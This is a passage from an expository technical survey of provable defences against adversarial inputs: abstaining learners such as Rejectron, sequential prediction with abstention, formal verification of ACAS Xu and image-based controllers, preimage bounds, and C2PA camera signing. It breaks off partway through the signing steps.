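The warm-up scores are weak evidence that the real goal is achievable. Brown and colleagues had themselves shown that a trivial defence could stop both pixel attacks by adding a little random noise to each picture and reporting only the chosen label, without a confidence score. One attack moves along the boundary between the two labels, which the noise keeps shifting, and the other relies on changes in the confidence score. Neither measure would help against someone who looks for a picture of a bird that the network labels a bicycle.

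### Why a learner needs a batch of test inputs

Even 90 days without a successful attack would not prove that a defence makes no mistakes. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved a guarantee that holds for arbitrary test inputs but allows some errors. They study tasks with two labels, positive and negative. A fixed rule f, from a known class of rules, gives every input its true label. The learner, which is the algorithm that produces the classifier, receives correctly labelled training examples from a clean source P. The test inputs come from a source Q, which can be anything.

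The guarantee depends on the VC dimension of the class, which measures its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each rule labels numbers positive if they lie inside some interval and negative otherwise. These rules can label two points in all four ways. With three points, no interval contains the outer two but not the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2.

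A learner that accepts arbitrary inputs has to be able to abstain, because the training data may not determine the label of an input far from it, and an attacker who finds one misclassified input can submit it repeatedly.

Abstention alone is not enough, even for intervals. Suppose the learner has 1,000 training numbers, all labeled negative. If there is a positive interval, it lies in one of the 1,001 gaps between or beside these numbers. The learner must accept inputs in most of the gaps and label them negative, or it would refuse most new clean inputs. If the interval lies in an accepted gap, an attacker who knows this can choose every test input from the interval, and the learner will mislabel all of them.

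The learner can avoid this if it sees the test inputs, without labels, before it answers. Suppose there are 1,000 of them. The learner refuses to label the inputs in any gap that holds more than 20, and labels the rest negative. The interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most 20 mistakes, wherever the attacker puts the inputs. It rarely refuses clean inputs, because they average about one per gap and the chance that any gap holds more than 20 of them is below one in 2,000.

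The task is easier if some training numbers are positive. The learner then makes no mistakes, and it refuses to classify only the numbers in the two gaps between the outermost positive examples and their nearest negative neighbours.

### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues extended this idea to every class with a finite VC dimension. Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs.

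1. Find a rule h in the class that makes no errors on the training examples.
2. Search the class for a rival rule c that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible. At the start, all test inputs count as accepted.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, refuse every input on which they disagree, and return to step 2.
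4. Otherwise stop, and use h to label everything that remains.

In the interval example, h labels everything negative, and each rival is an interval that covers the test inputs in the most crowded gap. With ε = 0.02 and a batch of 1,000 test inputs, the algorithm keeps rejecting inputs until no gap has more than 20 accepted ones.

The limit on mistakes follows from the stopping rule. The true rule f belongs to the class and agrees with h on the training examples, so f is a possible rival. If h mislabelled more than a fraction ε of the batch, f would disagree with h on all those inputs, and the algorithm could not have stopped.

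The guarantee that the algorithm refuses few clean inputs relies on the training data. In each round, the algorithm refuses more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. It never refuses a training example. If a few rules from a simple class define the refused region, and none of the n clean training examples falls in it, few new clean inputs are likely to fall in it either.

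For a class of VC dimension d, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The share of the batch that the classifier mislabels is at most ε*, and so is the share of clean inputs that it refuses, where

ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

For d = 10, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, this is about 2%. The bound covers every possible batch, including one from a white-box attacker who has studied the training data and h. The learner decides what to refuse after the attacker has chosen the batch.

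Ignoring logarithmic factors, ε* is of order √(d/n). In ordinary learning, where training and test inputs come from the same distribution, the error is of order d/n. Halving that error takes about twice as much data, while halving Rejectron's bound takes about four times as much. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no algorithm can do better than √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs. They also proved that when the attacker picks the batch, a large training set cannot make up for a small batch.

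A 2% limit on mistakes allows 20,000 wrong answers out of a million, which is too many if an attacker needs only one. The designer can choose a smaller ε, but the limit on clean refusals then rises in proportion to 1/ε. In the same example, a 0.1% limit on mistakes still allows 1,000 of them and raises the limit on clean refusals to about 42%. The theorem's guarantee is therefore much weaker than the contest's standard, which allows no confident mistakes.

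### Why nothing limits refusals of attacked traffic

Goldwasser and colleagues call their setting PQ learning, because it limits refusals of inputs from P and mistakes on inputs from Q. No learner could guarantee both few mistakes and few refusals on inputs from Q. If an attacker puts the whole batch into one gap between negative training numbers, "all positive" and "all negative" both fit the training data. In one of those two cases, at least half of the learner's answers would be wrong, so it has to refuse nearly the whole batch to keep mistakes low.

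According to the theory, the share of the batch that the learner refuses is at most the share of clean inputs it would refuse plus the share that the attacker has changed. If the learner would refuse 2% of clean inputs and the attacker replaces 30% of the batch, the learner refuses at most 32% of the batch. If the attacker replaces the whole batch, the learner could refuse all of it.

Honest users still have some protection in a batch full of attacks. In this example, at most 2% of the batch consists of inputs that the attacker left alone but the learner refused. But this is an average over all users, and the refusals can fall mainly on people whose data are rare in the training set. Goldwasser and colleagues warn developers against using abstention as a substitute for collecting representative data.

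A related bound covers attackers who imitate clean data. It applies to inputs that are at most five times as common in attacked traffic as in clean traffic. If the learner refuses 2% of clean inputs, its refusals of these inputs make up at most 10% of attacked traffic. It must therefore answer most of them if they are a large share of that traffic, and the limit on mistakes still applies. Rejectron checks whether the rules that fit the training data agree on an input's label, while a density-based detector checks only whether the input looks typical.

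### A test on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. For the attack, they made 3,000 copies of one misclassified image of each letter, changing a single pixel in each copy by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. They mixed these with an equal number of clean images.

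The experiments used a second model, trained to tell training images from test images, in place of the search for rival rules. They refused any image that this model clearly identified as a test image. At a suitable threshold, this method refused few clean images and made few errors. SelectiveNet, a leading abstention method that decides what to refuse without looking at the test batch, had an error rate of 76.8% on the attacked images. On clean images, it had an error rate of 0.02% and refused 21.1%.

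The experiment confirms that a batch can expose an attack that is undetectable in any single image, but it is an easy case because half the batch consists of near-copies of eight pictures. An attacker with an image generator could send thousands of different pictures, and the simplified version has no proven guarantee if the second model fails to recognise them. The same model handled a more varied test, in which half the images were upper-case letters, but nobody had chosen those letters to cause errors. SelectiveNet also did well on that test, with an error rate of 0.81%.

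### When every refusal has a price

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, replaced the separate limits with a single loss that counts 1 for each mistake and a smaller fixed amount, α, for each refusal. Any rule that fits the training data could be the true one, so their learner computes its loss under each and chooses its refusals to make the largest of these losses as small as possible.

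Suppose α = 0.1, the training numbers are all negative, and 1,000 test inputs lie in 1,000 different gaps. The positive interval can cover only one gap, so the learner should label everything negative, for a loss of at most 1, rather than refuse everything, for a loss of 100. If 50 test inputs share one gap, the learner should refuse them, because answering could add 50 to the loss and refusing adds only 5. A simpler policy is to refuse every input whose label the training data do not determine, but Kalai and Kanade note that this can mean refusing everything even when there is no attack.

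With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost per test input is at most

α · (share of inputs the attacker changed) + (2d · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

For d = 10, n = 1,000,000, δ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, an attacker who changes 10% of the batch can raise the average loss to about 0.0104. Nearly all of that comes from refusing the changed inputs. The second term is only 0.0004, because it shrinks like d/n rather than √(d/n). Kalai and Kanade avoid the earlier lower bound by adding up the losses on the actual batch, without separately limiting refusals of clean inputs.

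Apart from that small second term, the result is as good as if the learner had been told in advance which inputs were attacked. It is less impressive when all the inputs come from an attacker, because the limit is then just above α, and a learner could achieve α by refusing everything.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems cannot wait for a batch of inputs before responding. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) replaces the batch with feedback after each round. In each of T rounds, the attacker either lets a clean input through or injects one of their own. The learner labels the input or abstains, then sees the true label, but never finds out whether the input was clean. Every wrong label counts as a mistake, while an abstention counts against the learner only if the input was clean.

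A learner that cannot abstain can fail on very simple rules. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 is positive if it is at or above an unknown cut-off. The class of such rules has VC dimension 1. The attacker keeps sending a number from the middle of the range where the cut-off could still be. Either label is consistent with the earlier examples, so whichever one the learner predicts, some possible cut-off makes it wrong, and the attacker can repeat this forever.

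A learner that can abstain and knows the distribution of clean inputs does much better. Goel and colleagues proved that its mistakes and clean abstentions together are of order d² · log T, however many inputs the attacker injects. In November 2026, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduced d² to d. Their algorithm keeps a set V of rules that could still be the true one and measures the remaining uncertainty by

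Θ(V) = 1 + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d ρ_d.

Here ρ_k is the probability that the rules in V can label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way, and the designer chooses the number β. For each new input, the algorithm does the following:

1. Split V into the rules that label the input positive and those that label it negative, and calculate Θ for each part.
2. If both values exceed three quarters of Θ(V), abstain.
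3. Otherwise give the label of the part with the larger Θ.
4. After a mistake, discard the rules that gave the wrong label.

A mistake leaves the algorithm with the part that had the smaller Θ, so Θ falls by at least a quarter. It starts no higher than (1 + β)^d and cannot fall below 1, because the true rule always stays in V. This limits the number of mistakes to

d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3).

Clean inputs rarely leave both parts large, and the expected number of abstentions on clean inputs is at most 2T/β. For d = 10 and β = T = 1,000,000, the algorithm makes at most about 480 mistakes and is expected to abstain on at most two clean inputs. These bounds hold even if the attacker injects nearly all the inputs and adapts to every answer.

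The cut-off example shows how this is possible. If clean inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the cut-off could be anywhere in a zone of width w, then Θ = 1 + βw. While w is above 1/β, a learner following the formula always guesses instead of abstaining, and each mistake at least halves the zone. After 20 mistakes the zone is narrower than a millionth, and the learner may start to abstain inside it. The attacker can keep sending inputs to that zone, but a clean input falls there less than once in a million rounds on average.

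Knowing the clean distribution is a very strong assumption, and nobody knows it for photographs. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, note that the straightforward way to estimate the quantities in the 2023 algorithm needs a sample size of T raised to a power that grows with d. If the power is d itself, the example with d = 10 needs 10⁶⁰ samples.

### When the clean distribution is unknown

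Without that knowledge, the learner has only a history that the attacker has contaminated. Blanchard and colleagues describe how the attacker can mislead the learner by sending many copies of an input whose label is already settled. Unsettled inputs then make up a smaller share of the history, so an estimate based on that share would show little remaining uncertainty, even though nothing has changed for clean inputs.

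*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension. Blanchard and colleagues improved it in November by counting the unsettled groups of inputs in the history instead of estimating their share. They show that only a limited number of inputs in the history would cause the learner to abstain if placed last. Clean inputs are equally likely to arrive in any order, so after many of them, the learner is unlikely to abstain on the newest.

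| What the learner knows | Limit on mistakes | Limit on expected clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| The clean distribution (Blanchard and colleagues) | d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3) | 2T/β |
| Only the mixed history (Yu and Blanchard) | order T^(3α), for α up to 1/3 | order d² · T^(1−α), apart from logarithms |
| Only the mixed history (Blanchard and colleagues) | order T^α, for α below 1 | order d · T^(1−α) |

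In this table, α controls the tradeoff between mistakes and abstentions. In the last row, the best choice of α makes the bounds on both of order √(dT). For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the explicit bound on mistakes is then about 21,500, compared with 480 for a known distribution. The bound on clean abstentions rises from two to a constant multiple of about 3,200.

Edelman and Goel proved that no algorithm can close this gap, using a class of VC dimension 1. Suppose a million rounds are divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block draws its inputs from its own set of 1,000 candidates, exactly one of which is positive. One block, chosen at random, is clean. The attacker injects all the others, and the learner cannot tell which block is clean.

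The learner is wrong about once in 1,000 times if it labels an unfamiliar candidate negative, and if it abstains, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the input was clean. Either choice therefore adds an expected loss of order 1/1,000 per round, for a total of order 1,000 over a million rounds, which is the square root of T. Blanchard and colleagues extended the argument to all VC dimensions and showed that the trade-off in the last row is the best possible, apart from constant factors.

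The last two rows also assume an attacker who fixes every injected input before the first round. Guarantees against a white-box attacker who watches the answers and adjusts require extra structure in the class. Edelman and Goel achieve a combined error of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, for straight-line boundaries in the plane.

Blanchard and colleagues cover flat boundaries in any number of dimensions p, but their bound includes a factor of p⁵. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so p⁵ is about 3 × 10¹⁷ and the bound is too large to be informative for any realistic number of rounds. Yu and Blanchard leave open whether every class with a finite VC dimension has a useful guarantee against attackers who adapt.

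### Refusing a whole batch, and the cost of computing

The bounds so far describe how much data a learner needs, but not how long it must compute. Rejectron's search for a rival rule can take impractically long even for simple classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) replaces it with an easier search for rules that avoid one of the two kinds of error. Even this easier search seems to be hard for halfspaces, the rules that split the input space with a flat boundary. Researchers believe the time it takes must grow exponentially with the square root of the number of dimensions.

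*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) proposed a coarser kind of abstention, in which the learner accepts or refuses the whole test batch. The learner must have low error on any batch it accepts, and it must accept with high probability when the batch comes from the same source as the training data. This led to fast algorithms for halfspaces and some other classes when the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve.

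The early algorithms could refuse a whole batch after a tiny shift, so an attacker might deny service to every honest user in it by injecting a few inputs. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) designed versions that tolerate a moderate shift and gave the first reasonably fast PQ learners for halfspaces and decision trees. These results still require training inputs that follow a bell curve or a similarly simple distribution, which photographs do not.

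That requirement is hard to drop. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that if the algorithm must work for every clean source, refusing whole batches is no easier than refusing single inputs. When a batch-level learner refuses, it has detected a difference between training and test inputs. Their method uses many of these weak signals to divide the input space into regions. It refuses the regions where nearly all the inputs come from the test source, and uses the batch-level learner's labels in the regions where that learner accepts. PQ learning of halfspaces, which refuses single inputs, appears to be computationally hard, so the batch-level version appears to be hard too.

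Klivans and colleagues also found a way around this for halfspaces by letting the learner request labels for points of its choice before it receives the test batch. Their method uses randomly placed points, but for images, nearly all such points would be visual noise that no person could label.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends batch-level guarantees to neural networks that predict a number. The guarantees assume nothing about where the test inputs come from, but they require a limit on the size of the test labels. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth units and well-behaved training data, the running time is polynomial. For more general networks, it grows exponentially with a quantity that includes the width of the first layer and doubles with each further layer. This makes the guarantee computationally infeasible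 for networks as large as those used to classify photographs.

### What replaces the provenance premise

None of these guarantees requires an input to lie near clean data. They instead assume that a fixed rule from a known, simple class gives every input its true label. They also assume that the learner has either clean training data or a stream that contains some clean inputs, and that it receives either a batch of test inputs in advance or the true labels afterwards.

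The labelling rule is the biggest difficulty for deep networks. A network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights. For a VC dimension of 10 million, Rejectron's formula requires about 2 trillion training examples, and as many test inputs, to bring both limits down to 2%. CIFAR-10, by comparison, has 50,000 training images. A much smaller class would need less data, but it probably would not contain the rule people use to recognise birds.

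A developer could also run Rejectron with a network and use ordinary training to search for the rival rule. The proof would then no longer apply, because training may not find a rival that exists.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider a class of rules that only approximates the true labels. They prove that if the best rule in the class has an error rate of up to η on both clean and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that mistakes and clean refusals are both below √(η/8), which is 3.5% for η = 1%. That would be tolerable for many uses, but the best rule's error rate must also stay within η on attacked traffic, and it is 100% if the attacker sends only pictures that the rule gets wrong. The developer would have to show that no attacker can find many such pictures, which is close to the original problem.

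The assumption of clean training data is easier to defend, because a developer can collect and label the examples. Rejectron still works if an attacker adds correctly labeled examples. Wrong labels are more serious because they can remove the true rule from the set of possible rivals.

Whether batches or feedback are available depends on the system. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a platform could run an offensive-image detector once a day on all the images it has received and send those the detector refuses to classify to human reviewers. A phone that unlocks by face recognition has to accept or reject each face immediately, and it gets no feedback when it has let in the wrong person.

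Blanchard and colleagues give an example in which feedback comes automatically. A processor guesses which branch a program will take, starts work on it early, and soon gets feedback on whether the guess was right. If it abstains, it waits until the branch is known. For photographs, a person would have to check the answers. Blanchard and colleagues also have a version of their method that needs no label after an abstention, but it still needs feedback on every mistake.

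The theory does not cover inputs without a true label. It assumes that f labels every possible input, so even static must be either a bird or a bicycle. Rejectron might refuse a large amount of static, because different rules that fit the training data could easily disagree about it, but the theorem does not require this. The contest also excluded such inputs. A system that receives static needs a separate basis for refusing it, such as Meinke and Hein's density-based guarantee.

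## Certifying the whole input space or a generator's range

The learning guarantees need a batch of inputs or feedback, and they allow some mistakes. For a network with only a few input variables, a developer can sometimes prove that the network meets a requirement on every possible input, without assuming anything about where an input came from.

### Collision avoidance with five inputs

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, then built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine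 which network the system uses. The network scores five options ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system advises the one with the lowest score.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties that these networks should have. Each property names a box of inputs and a condition on the scores. Property 3, for example, concerns an intruder almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

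- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction within 0.06 radians of straight ahead
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly head-on
- speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder.

"Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score for any input in this box. The box's limits describe a kind of encounter and don't depend on distance from a recorded example. The box fills only about one forty-millionth of the operating range by volume. Property 7 covers the whole range for one network, which must never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

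### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Reluplex proves a property by searching for an input that violates it and showing that none exists. For example, suppose a network has one input x and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the property is that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. The output is x when x is zero or positive, and −x when x is negative. It is at most 1 in both cases, so no input violates the property.

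With 300 units, each either on or off, checking every combination could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex tries to avoid most of them:

1. Represent each unit by two variables, its value before and after the ReLU, and write the rest of the network as linear equations.
2. Add the limits of the input box and the opposite of the desired property.
3. Use the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, to bring every variable within its limits. The two values of a unit may contradict the ReLU rule for now.
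4. Repair the units that break the rule. If the same unit has needed five repairs, split the problem into one case where it is on and one where it is off.
5. Stop with a counterexample if everything fits together, or with a proof if every case ends in a contradiction.

After splits on about a tenth of the units, the tightened limits often settled all the others. The search was still slow:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
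|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit when the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| 3: no "clear of conflict" when the intruder approaches head-on | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| 6: "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7: no strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Unfinished | |
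| 8: only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" after an earlier "weak left", when vertical separation is large | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

Across all ten properties, Katz, Barrett and colleagues obtained 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples in about ten days of computing, and five checks did not finish. They judged 35 of the counterexamples acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice. The remaining counterexample, for property 8, confirmed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table.

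Verifiers now check these networks in seconds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest with 186 ACAS Xu checks, each limited to 116 seconds. Three programs finished all of them: they proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47. On property 1, one of the three took between one and three seconds per network, compared with Reluplex's average of 2.7 hours. Judging by the order of the published results, property 7 is false, and the winning program found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds.

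Another group of tests in the contest covers entire state spaces with two to six dimensions. Each network is a safety certificate for a control system and marks some states as safe. The verifier must check whether every marked state respects the safety limits and whether the controller never moves the system from a marked state to an unmarked one. Three programs settled all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six.

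The reliability of a proof also depends on the program that produced it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors can make Reluplex's results wrong. In the 2026 contest, the fourth-placed program gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, although none concerned ACAS Xu.

Even a correct proof covers only the network's response to the numbers it receives. If an attacker falsifies the intruder's distance, the network may give advice that fits the false distance rather than the real one.

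### Why images resist this approach

The number of cases grows too fast with the number of inputs. Cutting each input's range in half produces 32 boxes for ACAS Xu, but a 925-digit number of boxes for a CIFAR-10 image. Splitting on units instead of inputs does not remove the problem. In a small neighbourhood, many units stay on or off throughout, so the verifier can treat them as linear. Over the whole cube of possible images, far more units can switch, and each may need a split.

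Image tests in the contest therefore cover only inputs close to particular photographs. The winning program proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but each property concerned changes to a given picture. Even these local checks can be hard. For one CIFAR-10 network trained to resist changes of 2/255, the same program left 14.3% of checks unfinished after 1,000 seconds each.

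The other problem is that nobody can write down what to prove about an image classifier, and faster computers would not solve it. For ACAS Xu, engineers can describe a head-on encounter with a few inequalities. To state that a classifier labels every picture of a bird correctly, they would need a formula that picks out exactly the pixel arrays that show a bird, and that formula would itself be a perfect bird detector.

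Some properties of the whole input space can be defined without labels. Katz, Barrett and colleagues call a network globally robust if, for every pair of inputs within δ of each other, each output score differs by at most ε. They check this using two copies of the network side by side, and could prove it only for small networks. A network built with a known Lipschitz constant has a similar property by design. But Cullen and colleagues' useless classifier would also be globally robust, so global robustness cannot replace a proof that the labels are right.

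### Putting a generator in place of the camera

A generative model offers a way around both problems, because it has few inputs and its designer knows what each picture is meant to show. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this idea to a small aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. A camera on the wing supplies an image of 8 by 16 grey pixels. From these 128 numbers, a network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ, and a simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle:

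φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The team trained a generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. The generator takes the true p and θ as inputs, plus two latent numbers for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. They connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, and existing verifiers can handle it.

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells, or 16,384 in all.
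2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle over every state in the cell and every latent value between −0.8 and 0.8.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach in the next time step. The new position, for example, is p + vΔt · sin θ, where v is the speed and Δt the length of the step, so the largest p and θ in the cell give its upper limit.
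4. Repeat the calculation to find which starting cells could ever lead off the runway.

The cells and ranges include every motion the aircraft can make and some it can't, so a cell that passes is safe for every image the generator can produce from it. The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position there, as long as its initial heading error is reasonably small. If the error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for an aircraft that starts near the edge and points outwards.

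Katz, Corso and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only for images the generator can produce, and they measured how well those images represent real ones. For each training image o with state s, they computed the distance to the closest image that the generator G can make for that state:

d(o) = min over z of ‖G(z, s) − o‖.

A distance of 1 corresponds to switching one pixel from black to white. Measuring this distance revealed a weaker generator that left out large parts of the centre line's dashes. This check matters because a poor generator can make the proof easier by leaving the controller fewer images to handle correctly. The team narrowed the latent range from ±1 to ±0.8 after finding artefacts near the edges, and report that this barely affected the distances.

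The test images were also much simpler than a camera's. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the simplifications that made the calculation feasible, including shrinking colour images of 200 by 360 pixels (216,000 numbers) to 128 grey values and replacing the original generator with a smaller network that imitates it. Later researchers used the same approach for emergency braking, checking every image that a generator can render for each cell of a 100 × 100 grid. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still describes that benchmark as open.

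### Certifying a path between two pictures

For classifiers, researchers have mostly certified smaller parts of a generator's range. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, asked whether a classifier's answer about a face, such as whether the person is bald, stays the same as the head turns. They encoded a photograph and its mirror image as latent codes. Decoding points on the line segment between the codes produces pictures of the head at intermediate angles, and their method checks every point on the segment.

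Mirman and colleagues follow the line itself through the network. They don't draw one box around all these pictures, because it would also contain the pixel-by-pixel average of the two photographs, a meaningless double exposure. Each ReLU can bend the line, so it becomes a chain of straight segments. To stop the chain from growing too long, the method replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes and applies interval arithmetic to those. This allowed it to handle networks with nearly 100,000 units.

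The method can also bound the share of the line on which the classifier is right. Each piece has a weight equal to its share of the original line. Suppose the classifier is right throughout a box with weight 0.6, while a segment with weight 0.4 contains both right and wrong answers. The classifier is then certain to be right on between 60% and 100% of the line, whereas sampling would give only an estimate.

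But a line covers only a tiny part of a high-dimensional latent space, and an attacker can search in any direction away from it. Moving along a straight line may also change more than one feature of a picture. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) therefore requires each kind of change to follow a single latent direction and to vary smoothly along it, and notes that generative models rarely meet these requirements without extra work.

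Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, used a generative model to describe realistic changes to a given photograph. Their model, a conditional variational autoencoder, learns from examples of original and changed images, such as the same scene under different lighting. It takes an image x and a short code z, and produces a changed version g(x, z). The learned perturbation set is

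S(x) = { g(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

The limit ε now applies to the code instead of the pixels, so the set can include a large change in brightness and exclude a small amount of static. Developers can then train or certify a classifier over this set. Wong and Kolter prove that, by their measures of fit, a generator of this kind can approximate the changes in its training data. Using a learned set makes the distance part of the provenance premise more realistic, but the premise still requires every input to be a clean image x altered by a kind of change the generator has learned.

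### Inputs outside the generator's range

Certifying a generator's full range would rule out some attacks. Song and colleagues' search, for example, would fail if a proof covered every latent code it could use. The proof would not cover pictures from another generator or pixel values that an attacker sets directly. It assumes that inputs lie within one generator's range instead of near clean inputs, and an attacker has no reason to satisfy either assumption.

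Even faint noise can violate the new assumption. The taxiing generator has four inputs, so its images form a surface of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space, and almost any random change to the pixels moves an image off that surface. This matters in practice because the earlier study that supplied the controller also found sequences of noise that could make a neural network steer the aircraft off the runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues leave the combination of generated variation and noise to future work.

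An attacker can also defeat the taxiing guarantee with an image from inside the generator's range. The proof assumes that each image matches the aircraft's true position. If someone feeds the controller a runway image for a point five metres to the left of the aircraft, the controller will correct for an error that does not exist.

In principle, a developer could use the generator's range to build a defence that works without assumptions about where inputs come from. The developer would certify a neighbourhood of radius r around every picture the generator can make, and the system would refuse any input unless it found a generated picture within r. Every answer would then match the label intended for that picture. But the system would also refuse genuine photographs that the generator cannot closely reproduce, and the intended label may be wrong, as it was for some of Song and colleagues'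 digits.

Such a proof would also have to cover a far larger range of inputs than the cases verifiers have settled. The 2026 contest included networks that join an image generator to a second network that estimates the distance to a vehicle in the picture. The best programs settled 20 of 21 cases, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12, but each case covered only a small range of the generator's five inputs.

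### Regions of certified outliers

Another approach works backwards from an output to its preimage, the set of all inputs that produce it. If a network scores how familiar an input looks, the preimage of "familiar" is every input the system would accept, including those nobody has thought to test.

Computing this preimage exactly is infeasible for large networks, so researchers approximate it. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) introduces INVPROP, which computes a region certain to contain the whole preimage. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, which can also compute a region that lies entirely inside the preimage.

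Both kinds of region can come from linear bounds on the network. Suppose a detector accepts an input when its score s(x) is at least 0, and a verifier has shown that

x₁ − 1 ≤ s(x) ≤ x₁ + 0.5

for every input under consideration, where x₁ is the first input value. Every input with x₁ ≥ 1 then has a score of at least 0, so the detector certainly accepts it. Every input with x₁ < −0.5 has a negative score and is a certified outlier. Inputs in between remain undecided. PREMAP2 reduces the undecided part by choosing a ReLU unit, treating its on and off cases separately, and computing tighter bounds for each.

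Björklund and colleagues demonstrate certified outliers on inputs of two numbers, each between −2 and 2. A developer can draw the accepted region for such inputs and see whether it extends beyond the data, but nobody can draw the correct region for photographs for comparison.

Larger inputs are possible for some tasks. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* reports results with up to 8,112 input values and 167,000 units. However, Björklund and colleagues count INVPROP among the methods that divide the input space, which they say scale poorly beyond a few dimensions. PREMAP2 can analyse image classifiers because it divides on units instead, but in their main image example only the pixels in one patch vary. Those pixels may take any values, as if someone had put a sticker on a traffic sign.

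For such a patch, PREMAP2 can estimate the proportion of all possible patterns for which the prediction is certain to stay correct. This figure is useful for random damage, but nearly all possible patterns look like random noise, so a proportion of 99.9% would still leave room for a sticker an attacker designed to fool the classifier.

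## Proving that an input came from a sensor and a real scene

Proofs about a classifier do not restrict which inputs it receives, so a developer can also check where each input came from. For a photograph, this means establishing that the data came from a genuine sensor, that nobody altered it afterwards, and that nobody staged the scene in front of the sensor.

In an injection attack, the attacker feeds data into the system in place of the sensor's output. In a presentation attack, the sensor works properly, but the attacker puts a mask, print, screen or other fake object in front of it. Cryptography can protect data after capture, and several camera makers have built it into their products, but it doesn't prevent presentation attacks.

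### How a camera signs a photograph

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, is an industry group that publishes an open standard for recording where a picture came from. The standard relies on digital signatures. Each signing device has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Only the private key can produce a signature, but anybody can check one with the public key. C2PA (2025) describes the parts of the process in a guide to the standard:

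1. The device stores its private key, ideally in a protected chip that never releases it.
2. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for keys, issues a signing certificate that ties the public key to the product. (A signing certificate concerns a key and is unrelated to a robustness certificate.) It also records the product's security level.
3. When someone takes a photograph, the device computes a hash of the file, a short number that changes if even one bit of the file changes.
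4. The device puts the hash in a record called a manifest, adds statements such as "created", and signs the record with its private key.
5. A time-stamp authority can confirm that the picture and its manifest existed at a given time. A device that is offline can get this confirmation later.
6. The recipient recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the signing certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list.
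7. The recipient also checks whether the authority has revoked the signing certificate, for example because someone stole the key.

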